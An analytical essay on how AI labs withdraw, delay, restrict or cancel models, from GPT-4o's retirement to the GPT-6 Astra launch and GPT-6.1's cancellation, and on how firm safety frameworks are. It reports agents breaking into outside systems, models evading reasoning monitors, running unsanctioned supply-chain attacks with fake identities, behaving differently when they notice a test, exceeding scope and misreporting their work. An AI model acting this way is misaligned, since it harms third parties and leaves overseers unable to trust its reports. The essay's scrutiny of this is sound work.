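With GPT-4o, OpenAI had to choose between keeping a product that paying customers loved and acting on evidence that it was hurting some of them. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) cites an estimate that ChatGPT's mobile revenue rose 22% on the day OpenAI announced the model. A Wall Street Journal report reprinted by To Vima says that people inside the company credited it with big jumps in daily users. The model was popular partly because OpenAI had trained its updates on millions of users' choices between pairs of answers.

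On 4 August 2025, OpenAI admitted in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that GPT-4o sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". Three days later it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

OpenAI probably withdrew the model just to move everyone to GPT-5, which it considered both better and safer. The dates suggest a safety decision, but Willison (2025) recorded that OpenAI removed its other older models at the same time and without notice, and nobody had linked most of those to delusions.

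*OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that users protested immediately and some cancelled their subscriptions. The day after the launch, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers on the $20 plan and said OpenAI "will watch usage to determine how long to support it". By 12 August, everyone on a paid plan had it in their menu by default. VentureBeat reported that he promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed it again.

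That weekend Altman also wrote that OpenAI had been tracking people's attachment to its models for about a year. In the post, which Futurism quoted, he worried about users who were fragile and prone to delusion. But he said it was a mistake to suddenly remove the old models, because people had relied on them in their work.

The protesters wanted GPT-4o back for more than work. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to GPT-4o, 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks, and some did both. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who join a campaign are likely to feel more strongly than most users. Even so, OpenAI had reason to suspect that some of the demand came from the reliance it had just said it was worried about.

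*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who warned that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment a safety concern. The warning is reasonable but dangerous, because a company could use it to dismiss any complaint as a symptom of attachment.

Bringing GPT-4o back could reasonably be defended on safety grounds, because losing it overnight might have harmed the people who depended on it most. One user, Brandon Estrella, told the Journal that the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt. A company worried about such people might have restored the model for a fixed period, with extra safeguards, while helping them move to something else.

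OpenAI's version, by contrast, set no end date, and Altman tied the model's future to how many people used it rather than how many it harmed. The company also restored GPT-4o only to paying users, although free users, who cost OpenAI money to serve, could be just as attached or fragile. This is fairly strong evidence that revenue mattered more than safety that week, though the need to save computing power could partly explain why free users were treated differently.

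A later OpenAI decision fits the safety explanation better. In late September, about seven weeks after GPT-4o returned, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing a system that moved sensitive or emotional messages to GPT-5 or a reasoning model, even when the user had chosen GPT-4o. In a statement quoted by Willison, he acknowledged "strong reactions" from users. OpenAI was taking away part of what subscribers had paid for, in the conversations where many of them valued it most. Of all the decisions compared here, this one comes closest to a withdrawal that was based on evidence of harm and reduced usage.

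In October, Altman said publicly that GPT-4o was "a model that was causing some users harm that they really didn't want", but he promised that paying adults could keep it for now.

OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after 15 days' notice. OpenAI (2026) explained that newer models had improved and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, without mentioning harm. But people briefed on the decision told the Journal that officials had given another reason in internal meetings, that they found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harmful outcomes.

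If that is right, OpenAI gave a business reason in public and a safety reason in private, which is the opposite of what critics mean by pretext. It had an obvious motive, because a California judge had just consolidated 13 lawsuits over harm to ChatGPT users, and announcing that GPT-4o was too hard to make safe would have helped the families' lawyers. Those lawyers say the lawsuits pushed OpenAI to act, and they may be right.

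By then, retiring GPT-4o also cost OpenAI little. The Journal noted that 0.1% of users could mean hundreds of thousands of people. If 500,000 subscribers had cancelled a $20-a-month plan, OpenAI would have lost $120 million a year, less than 1% of its 2025 revenue. A permanent removal in August might have cost far more, because GPT-4o had been the default until the day GPT-5 came out.

The 0.1% figure may also have made the remaining risk look smaller than it was. Only paying users could choose GPT-4o, so its share among them was well above 0.1%. The last people to leave a chatbot are probably the ones most attached to it, so usage could fall by 99% while the number of people in trouble fell much less.

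The Human Line Project, a support group, told the Journal that most of the 300 cases of chatbot-related delusion it had collected involved GPT-4o. That doesn't prove the model was unusually dangerous, because it was the one most people used for more than a year. But by August, OpenAI's own tests had found that GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer bad answers than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. OpenAI kept offering GPT-4o for another six months to customers who wanted it.

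### What a company can undo

Developers argue that releasing a product is safer if they can withdraw it. A developer that hosts its model, unlike one that has published the weights, can withdraw a release for every user at once, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic update. Raghavan made a version of this argument when he said he couldn't promise that Gemini would never produce offensive results, but could promise that Google would "continue to take action whenever we identify an issue".

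The ability to withdraw a feature is a good reason to tolerate some uncertainty before launching it, if its mistakes are minor. But withdrawal protects people only if the company acts promptly. If a fault seriously harms ten people a day, a company that takes three weeks to act has allowed 210 people to be hurt. OpenAI retired GPT-4o 193 days after admitting its failings. At the same rate, a delay that long would harm 1,930 people, minus any protected by the new safeguards.

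Withdrawing a feature does not help people it has already harmed. After OpenAI removed the shared chats from Google, some still appeared in Bing and DuckDuckGo, according to a PCMag report quoted in APH Networks' *After Backlash, ChatGPT Removes Option to Have Private Chats Indexed by Google*. Anyone who had saved one of Grok's pictures could keep sharing it. In October 2026, eight months after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued the company over her death. They allege that the model drew up a 25-day plan for her to stop taking her seizure medicine and told her to hide it from her doctors, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (2026).

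A product also becomes harder to withdraw as more people depend on it. OpenAI was technically able to switch off GPT-4o at any time, but when it did so in August 2025, it restored the model within days. The promise to reverse a bad release is therefore least reliable for products that foster dependence, because the dependence that harms users also leads them to demand that the product stay.

Even the final retirement was incomplete. Four days later, OpenAI removed the version used in ChatGPT from its API, but Wu found that developers could still buy access to a version from November 2024. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were already building their own substitutes. OpenAI's safeguards for sensitive conversations in ChatGPT wouldn't necessarily protect people using those substitutes.

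## Models delayed, restricted or cancelled before release

Since 2019, developers have delayed, restricted or cancelled several models, citing safety, and critics have often suspected other motives. Withdrawing a model after release, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, takes it away from people who depend on it. A developer that holds a model back before release instead gives up future sales, which outsiders can only estimate.

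### GPT-2 and the first staged release

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only the smallest version, about a twelfth the size of the full model. It feared people would use the full version to write misleading news stories, impersonate others and produce spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

OpenAI used the pauses between GPT-2 releases to collect evidence. Partners at Cornell University asked people how credible the model's writing seemed. The full model scored 6.9 out of 10, against 6.7 for the half-size version that was already public, so releasing it seemed unlikely to add much danger. By November 2019, OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. Two computer science graduates had also trained their own copy of the full model in August, using about $50,000 worth of computing, which left less reason to withhold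 the original.

Delaying GPT-2 cost OpenAI almost nothing, because it was a research laboratory with no products to sell. The publicity may have been valuable, since OpenAI set up a profit-making arm in March 2019 and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. Nobody has shown that publicity influenced the decision, and Miles Brundage still defends the caution as reasonable. GPT-2 is a good example of how to release a model in stages, but we can't infer from it whether OpenAI would have waited if waiting had been expensive.

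### Anthropic's delay of Claude in 2022

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. It used the model for safety research instead of releasing it, because it didn't want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

Anthropic's reasoning was nearly the opposite of the argument for iterative deployment. OpenAI argues that early releases help society adjust, while Anthropic worried that an early release would make competitors hurry. ChatGPT's launch had roughly that effect on OpenAI's competitors.

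Imbrie, Daniels and Toner treated the delay as a costly signal in their CSET report, because Anthropic gave up early revenue and the chance to be first. (Altman was unhappy with the comparison. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that he had reprimanded Toner, then on his board, for a report that seemed to criticise OpenAI and praise its rival.)

A sceptic can reply that Anthropic didn't know how much it was giving up. Most of OpenAI's own staff expected ChatGPT to flop, and Anthropic had no better way to predict that a chatbot would attract a huge audience. A sacrifice is weaker evidence of good intentions if it looked small at the time. Anthropic was also a young company that might have struggled to serve millions of users.

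Still, Anthropic decided to wait when there had been no breach, lawsuit or pressure from regulators. Its motive is therefore easier to judge than those of developers in the 2026 cases, who had all three to worry about.

### Mythos Preview and the restricted model as a product

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, including Apple. Mythos can exploit software vulnerabilities as well as find them (MacRumors, 2026). The safety argument for this restriction is strong, because a company that makes an operating system can repair flaws before attackers have anything as good if it gets the model first. Repairs also take time. By August, AI was finding so many bugs that Apple had limited submissions to its bug bounty programme because it couldn't keep up.

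Anthropic gave up sales to customers outside the partner group, though it is hard to estimate how many. Partners such as Apple are among the richest customers in the world, and serving only a few users takes less computing power, which Anthropic was short of that summer. Restricting access also makes it harder for rivals to copy the model by training on its outputs.

By September, restricted access had become part of Anthropic's product range. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a post on a personal blog, says Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 on 1 September alongside Mythos 5.1, which it reserved for hand-picked organisations. The blogger complained that every laboratory now has a model you can't use.

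A company sacrifices much less by restricting a dangerous model if it has a less dangerous general model to sell. Anthropic's restriction may well protect people, but it doesn't show what the company would do if its only new model were too dangerous to release widely.

### Restrictions imposed by the government

The US government also restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in 2026. The companies' compliance is weak evidence of their motives, since even a careless developer would comply. OpenAI's response to the restrictions is slightly stronger evidence. It objected to government approval becoming the long-term default and opened GPT-5.6 to the public after only 13 days.

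OpenAI may have had good reasons to object, as the security benefit of limiting access to a short list of users was never obvious. But GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face in July, the month of its general release. The government's caution looks better in hindsight, even though the danger came from OpenAI's own tests rather than from a customer.

### The Hugging Face breach and the August pause

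OpenAI's record in the second half of 2026 includes a delay, a restriction and a cancellation within about two months.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- |
| July | Its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and it then paused some frontier training for two weeks |
| 7 August | It announced that Astra might have "Critical" cyber capabilities and slowed the release |
| 18 August | It announced that it was pausing some model work over safety concerns |
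| 28 August | It restarted a large training run |
| 1 September | It rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity |
| 3 September | It released GPT-6 Astra |
| Week of 21 September | It launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and paused training of its most advanced models |
| 28 September | It cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 17 November | It released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol |

The breach happened during ExploitGym, a test of whether models can turn software flaws into working attacks. The agents attacked another company's systems, which were outside the test. According to MacRumors, OpenAI was running GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model that was not Astra. The Next Web reported that fifteen state attorneys general ordered OpenAI to preserve evidence, including any notes the agents had left for future versions of themselves.

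According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then paused certain frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it improved isolation, network controls and monitoring. It resumed smaller work under stricter rules but held back some larger reinforcement learning runs until 28 August. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experiments.

The pause affected models that OpenAI hadn't finished, so the company could keep selling GPT-5.6 Sol. It left that model on sale because it believes the production safeguards in the customer version would have prevented the breach. OpenAI mainly lost time, which can set a company back in a close race, but it still released GPT-6 Astra 56 days after GPT-5.6, about its usual interval.

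Almost any company would stop to repair its systems after its software attacked another firm. Suppose 95% of companies with a safety veto would pause after such a breach, and 80% of companies without one would also pause, under pressure from lawyers, customers and regulators. An outsider who thought a veto was 50% likely should raise that estimate only to 54% after seeing a pause.

Anthropic, whose models had also got into outside systems during tests that summer, made a different choice. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that, days before OpenAI's announcement of 18 August, Anthropic had again defended its safeguards as strong enough for it to keep up its pace.

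Anthropic had the healthier finances of the two, so a shortage of money doesn't explain its decision well. Its safeguards may have been better, or it may have been overconfident in them or afraid of losing its lead.

### GPT-6 Astra, delayed and then released

OpenAI began to slow Astra's release before it knew how dangerous the model was. On 7 August it told Axios that it "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It expanded its tests and stopped internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Acting on suspicion puts the burden of proof on OpenAI, which Brundage accused of no longer wanting to bear it.

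The tests supported the suspicion. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it made a new test from 20 serious, more recently discovered flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new test, and found and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it. When experts had Astra attack a well-protected browser, it built an attack that could run commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a file.

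Before OpenAI could release such a model under its own rules, it had to address the dangers that criminals might use it and that the model might attack something without being asked. To reduce misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more often. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because some requests still got through, OpenAI added classifiers and monitored risky accounts more closely. It also reserved the most advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers.

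OpenAI relied mainly on training to guard against unprompted attacks, with automatic monitors as a second layer. The monitors read the model's reasoning and stop actions that look unauthorised. The Next Web reported that this monitoring adds 20% to the computing OpenAI needs. Because the extra computing is needed for as long as the monitors run, the monitoring is better evidence of serious intent than a two-week pause, though OpenAI could quietly reduce it.

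The monitors can miss sabotage. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded in carrying out sabotage. OpenAI says the model rarely attempts anything like this unprompted. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many serious misbehaviour flags as GPT-5.6 Sol.

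That reply depends on the tests being accurate. Transformer, a publication about AI, pointed out that Astra was remarkably aware of being evaluated and so might be behaving well in order to pass. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the information behind this criticism, but it launched Astra without solving the problem.

Safety evidence changed the date and conditions of Astra's launch, but it was still unclear whether such evidence could stop a major launch altogether. OpenAI never suggested that it might abandon the model. On 10 August, three weeks before the company announced that the safeguards were good enough, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI would eventually release it.

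### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the model after researchers raised concerns during internal tests (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help.

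Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and worse at what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". She said it wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It would also go ahead without asking permission, and it sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

Exceeding instructions and misreporting the work are each more dangerous when they occur together. A user has a chance to undo the damage if the assistant honestly reports that it exceeded its instructions. But if an assistant deletes a folder it had no permission to touch and then says the job is complete, the user may not find out for weeks.

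"Cancelled" slightly overstates what happened. Beaumont (2026), reporting for the Associated Press in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, called it a delay. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reported that OpenAI would keep using the same base model for future versions of GPT-6. The company therefore gave up one finished version, and whatever it had spent on the later stages of training, but kept the base model.

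OpenAI also had other models to sell. As Gangwar noted, it had launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna only the week before. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) compares GPT-6.2 Sol's prices with those of GPT-6.1 Sol, so OpenAI released a smaller model in the 6.1 series. The next flagship arrived on 17 November. OpenAI therefore went without a new flagship for 17 to 47 days longer than planned, depending on which day in October it had intended.

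OpenAI's sales over that period give a rough idea of what this could have cost. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, 20% less than it had hoped, which implies a target of about $62.5 billion. If that gap opened steadily over two months, OpenAI took in about $1 billion less than it wanted. The Journal's sources mostly blamed GPT-6.2, but that model was on sale for only the last two weeks, so the lack of a new flagship in October may also have contributed.

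The cancelled model can't account for the whole billion, and it might have disappointed customers too. But even a fraction of that sum is a real cost for a company making heavy losses. Of everything OpenAI did in 2026, this decision best fits a sincere strategy, because the company acted on its own testers' evidence and gave up a model it considered more capable before any customer had used it.

### The model that stayed on sale

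On the same day, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). In a supply-chain attack, the attacker reaches victims through software they rely on, for example by hiding malicious code in a free program that thousands of companies use. AISI examined whether GPT-6 Astra would carry out such an attack without permission when asked only to complete a cybersecurity test.

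GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of simulations run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). It created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against correct security reviews. AISI had switched off the classifiers designed to block such attacks, because it wanted to see what the model would attempt. Other AI models simulated the whole environment, so nothing GPT-6 Astra did could affect real systems.

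These results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra stays within its limits better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own test, based on the Hugging Face breach, Astra never attacked the forbidden targets. One possible explanation is that OpenAI had trained Astra to behave well in situations like those in its test, and the improvement didn't extend to the situations AISI invented. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford similarly warned about GPT-6.1 that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem doesn't necessarily fix the cause.

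Another explanation is that Astra knew it was in a simulation and saw no harm in attacking imaginary targets. AISI found that the model often seemed aware of the simulation. But Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team, said the behaviour was still concerning because the model's reasoning was uncertain and it also attacked targets it had described as real.

AISI did this work before Astra's public release, and Transformer discussed the findings in the week of the launch. OpenAI almost certainly knew about them when it released Astra. It could argue that customers' versions have the classifiers that AISI switched off, and that the simulations don't show how often the model would attack in normal use. Those are reasonable arguments for keeping Astra on sale. They would also have applied to GPT-6.1, which OpenAI could have released with the same classifiers and monitors.

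The most likely difference is that GPT-6.1 did worse than its predecessor, since Jain described its faults as regressions. A rule against regressions is useful because it stops a developer from gradually trading safety for ability. But it doesn't show that the predecessor was safe enough. If GPT-6 Astra was already too prone to exceed its instructions, a successor that was just as prone to do so could still pass.

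### GPT-6.2 Astra compared with GPT-6.1

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to customers 50 days after cancelling GPT-6.1. It priced the model 20% below GPT-6 Astra, at $8 per million input tokens (pieces of text) and $40 per million output tokens. OpenAI also claimed that the new model scored 5.2 points higher on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card, in which OpenAI found that both new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those that involved working as agents. OpenAI therefore seems to have fixed at least some of GPT-6.1's problems with scope. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

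They did worse on honesty. Both were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. For example, a model might fail to find a file it needs, finish the task another way and not mention the problem. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding assistant, that substantially reduced these omissions. Such instructions can help one product's customers, but they don't change what the model learned in training, as OpenAI found with the goblins.

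This fault seems very similar to one of the two that stopped the release of GPT-6.1, which also gave users a false account of what it had done. GPT-6.1 may have been much worse, perhaps inventing results where GPT-6.2 only leaves out a problem. Unless OpenAI publishes the two models' scores side by side, outsiders can't tell whether it fixed most of the problem or became willing, between September and November, to release a model with a fault this serious.

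Financial pressure may have influenced OpenAI's decisions. Its sales had been growing quickly when it cancelled GPT-6.1 in September, but they had been flat for weeks when it released GPT-6.2 in November. If money influences safety decisions, OpenAI would probably have applied a stricter standard in September than in November. The dates are consistent with this, but also with the simpler explanation that engineers spent seven weeks improving the model.

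GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing when OpenAI was testing it, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that similar alignment scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground. Suppose, for illustration, that models never misbehave when they recognise a test. If one model recognises half of its tests and misbehaves in 10% of the rest, testers will record misbehaviour in 5% of tests. A later model that recognises 80% of its tests and gets the same score must misbehave in 25% of the situations it takes to be real.

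Nobody knows how closely GPT-6.2's behaviour matches that of the model in this example. But the problem affects the cancellation as well as the later release, because OpenAI caught GPT-6.1 when it misbehaved in tests. If later models learn to recognise tests and behave well in them, even a developer that sincerely intends to cancel bad models will catch fewer of them.

### Whether holding back is marketing

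A warning that a model is too dangerous to release is also a claim that the model is powerful. Newsquawk's investor note *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities, reports Axios* observed that people have read such announcements either as real restraint or as "capability marketing dressed as caution". Jackson predicted that GPT-6.1 would face the same accusation of marketing, though he thinks many people in the industry sincerely believe in the dangers.

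The accusation is more plausible for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-6.1, which customers could not buy. OpenAI spent August telling the public how good Astra might be at hacking, and then launched it with the slogan "Welcome to the AGI era", as Axios reported. People who had followed the warnings already knew that an impressive model was coming.

The kind of danger also affects whether disclosing it could help sell a model. Companies pay for a model that can find security flaws, so reporting that ability could attract customers. Few want an assistant that misreports its work and uses their accounts without asking, so admitting to those faults is unlikely to help sell the next version.

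Independent evidence also supports OpenAI's warnings about hacking, though the company may have enjoyed the attention they brought. AISI tested both Astra models with their safeguards off on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had designed without any deliberate weakness (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Both models took over the network in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

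Critics of the marketing theory point to three signs that the GPT-6.1 announcement hurt OpenAI, and they are not equally good.

Jackson noted that some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic's models. Such threats are easy to make, and most people who post them probably stay, but the threats do show that some customers saw the cancellation as a reason to leave.

He also argued that investors were responding badly to talk of danger. Reuters' *AI-linked Asian stocks slump after top lab CEOs call for slowing down* (2026) reported sharp falls on 14 September, two weeks before the cancellation. OpenAI's leaders would have known by then that bad news about safety might lower share prices. But investors were reacting to the prospect of slower development across the whole industry, and OpenAI has no listed shares. The falls make it less likely that OpenAI expected to gain financially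 from looking cautious, but they do not show how the GPT-6.1 announcement affected the company's value.

The timing is the most ambiguous part. AFP's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) noted that the news came one day before DevDay, OpenAI's annual conference for software developers. A company would normally want to show a new flagship model there, and Jackson thought that scrapping one just beforehand would hurt. However, OpenAI's president was also due at a White House meeting on AI the next day, and news of a voluntary cancellation would have been useful there. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the Journal published its story. But Jain had given the Journal an interview, so the company had at least some say in how the news came out.

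Publicity therefore doesn't explain the cancellation very well, though it may explain why OpenAI talked about it so openly. A company can make a decision for safety reasons and then use it for publicity.

### Whether it was ordinary prudence

Andrea Baronchelli, a professor at City St George's, University of London, found it strange that anyone was debating OpenAI's decision. He told the Science Media Centre that nobody would ask whether a carmaker should knowingly sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. On this view, OpenAI deserves no more praise than any manufacturer that keeps a faulty product off the market.

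The comparison is fair, and it also suggests a commercial reason to cancel. After a summer of break-ins, a model that used outside services without permission could have brought lawsuits, angry business customers and new regulation, so a company that cared only about its legal bills might also have cancelled it. OpenAI had also just disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites, which had led it to pause training again the week before.

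Critics accused OpenAI of lacking ordinary prudence over the hurried tests of GPT-4o and the later sycophantic update. If OpenAI now stops a launch because of what its testers find, it has started to show the prudence expected of a carmaker, which weakens the accusation. That would still be only one stopped launch, at a time when the whole industry was under scrutiny.

The carmaker comparison also leaves out that engineers can say how often a brake fails and what failure rate is too high. Baronchelli himself noted that the information OpenAI had released didn't show how likely GPT-6.1 was to cause harm. Jain's phrase "didn't quite meet the bar" implies a standard but doesn't specify it.

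### Who should make the decision

Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision, but he found it "incredibly worrying" that the decision was OpenAI's to make. A company earns more if it has the best model on the market, so it always has a reason to talk itself into a launch. He also doubted that OpenAI had earned the public's trust. It had repeatedly failed to contain its models, and when its agents accessed medical data belonging to the Australian government, it apparently didn't tell officials for weeks.

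His argument would hold even if OpenAI were entirely trustworthy, because its restraint doesn't bind anyone else. Anthropic could use the delay to win customers, and companies that are behind, such as Google and Meta, have strong incentives to ignore safety concerns and catch up. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. Barez welcomed the cancellation but also called for independent oversight, and for evaluators who can work without companies shaping the rules for their own benefit. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield said that the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see.

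A developer could argue that it knows its model better than any official does. OpenAI's own researchers found the faults in GPT-6.1, and an outside body with two weeks and limited access might have missed them. That is a good reason to keep internal testers powerful, but the company doesn't need to hold the only veto. In aviation, manufacturers test their own aircraft and can refuse to deliver one, and a regulator can also ground it.

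An outside veto might also make it easier for a company to hold back a model voluntarily. If a regulator applied the same standard for deception to every developer, OpenAI would have less reason to fear that holding back a model would lose customers to a rival whose model had the same fault. Companies' motives would also matter less, since even a company that wanted to launch regardless would have to wait.

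The restrictions on GPT-5.6 show that a government can delay a launch. But the US government declined to publish its AI security framework, so the public could check its reasons for restricting the model no better than it could check OpenAI's reasons for cancelling the next one.

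## Whether commitments hold when they cost something

After cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI was still free to release the next model under a looser standard. A promise made in advance limits that freedom, because the company commits itself before it knows what it will have to give up to keep the promise.

Suppose a company's testers object to ten launches. Waiting would cost $10 million in nine cases and $2 billion in the other. A company that decides case by case can wait nine times, go ahead with the launch that would be most expensive to delay, and still claim that it listened to its testers 90% of the time. If it had promised to wait whenever they objected, it would have to give up the $2 billion, break its promise, or publicly change it. Because waiting costs so much more in that case, outsiders learn more from it than from the other nine.

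The test is weaker if the company can easily change the promise. OpenAI calls its Preparedness Framework "a living document". The company's Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes, but leadership decides on them, as it does on launches. The chief executive can therefore both judge whether a model meets the rules and rewrite those rules, subject only to the board.

Some changes to a company's commitments are improvements. OpenAI was right to drop its limits on the length of GPT-3's output once a trial showed that they did little. A revision looks like learning if the company has found out something about the danger or the safeguard, but like retreat if it has found out only that the promise has become expensive to keep.

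### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed the company to deploy a model only if its "post-mitigation score" was medium or lower. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced this with a rule that models with "High" capability need safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk. The change is smaller than it sounds, because the old score also measured risk after safeguards.

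The more controversial change was a clause about competitors. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

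OpenAI's reason is that a rival's release raises the risk to everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. If anyone can download a model that explains how to make a pathogen, OpenAI protects few people by making its own model refuse to.

In *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), Gary Marcus said the clause showed that "competitive pressure—not safety" governed OpenAI's decisions. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said "the race to the bottom is speeding up".

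The conditions are meant to prevent such a race, but they still allow large cuts to safeguards. Suppose we could score safeguards out of 100, and a careless rival releases a model with safeguards worth 20. OpenAI could cut its own from 80 to 21 and still be more protective. Only the condition about overall risk would stop it, and OpenAI makes that assessment itself. If five companies each weaken their safeguards because they consider a 2% increase in total risk too small to matter, together they raise it by about 10%.

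The duty to announce an adjustment is the best part of the clause, since it would let outsiders see that the promise had been weakened. But under another passage in the framework, the Safety Advisory Group is to consider other companies' deployments whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and that passage doesn't require an announcement.

OpenAI made some rules stricter in the same update. For example, it began to require safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capability. But it also stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk and gave safety drills a lower priority. According to Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, it also dropped a requirement to test fine-tuned models. Adler accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was glad overall that it had updated the framework.

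OpenAI had a reasonable case on persuasion. An outside safety researcher told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion is hard to measure before release and that terms of service might deal with it well enough. OpenAI also said it made the update because it was releasing models more often and needed automated tests that could keep up. That reason is less reassuring, because a company that put safety first might have slowed its releases to allow time for testing.

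The framework's strictest promise was that if a model reached "Critical" capability, OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August 2026, with GPT-6 Astra nearing the threshold, Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September and released it two days later.

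This may be how the rule ought to work. OpenAI anticipated the threshold and slowed down before it had to, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes the new safeguards as guiding the company's pace. But OpenAI wrote the standard and judged that it had met it, and a company can make a halt as short as it likes if the halt lasts only until the company has specified its own safeguards.

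Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, so there is also some doubt about who was doing the work that summer.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 Anthropic narrowed the promise. Under the revised policy, quoted in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, it would delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

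Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone for the company to stop training models while its competitors raced ahead. This is a serious argument, because if Anthropic paused for six months and three rivals didn't, the public would face nearly the same danger and Anthropic would have less influence over what happens next.

But Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, when it already had strong competitors. At the time, it hoped that other companies would copy its policy and that governments would follow with laws. By 2026 it had learned that rivals hadn't adopted anything binding enough. That is new evidence about what Anthropic would lose by pausing and how much good pausing alone would do. It doesn't suggest that the models had become safer or that the original safeguards were unnecessary.

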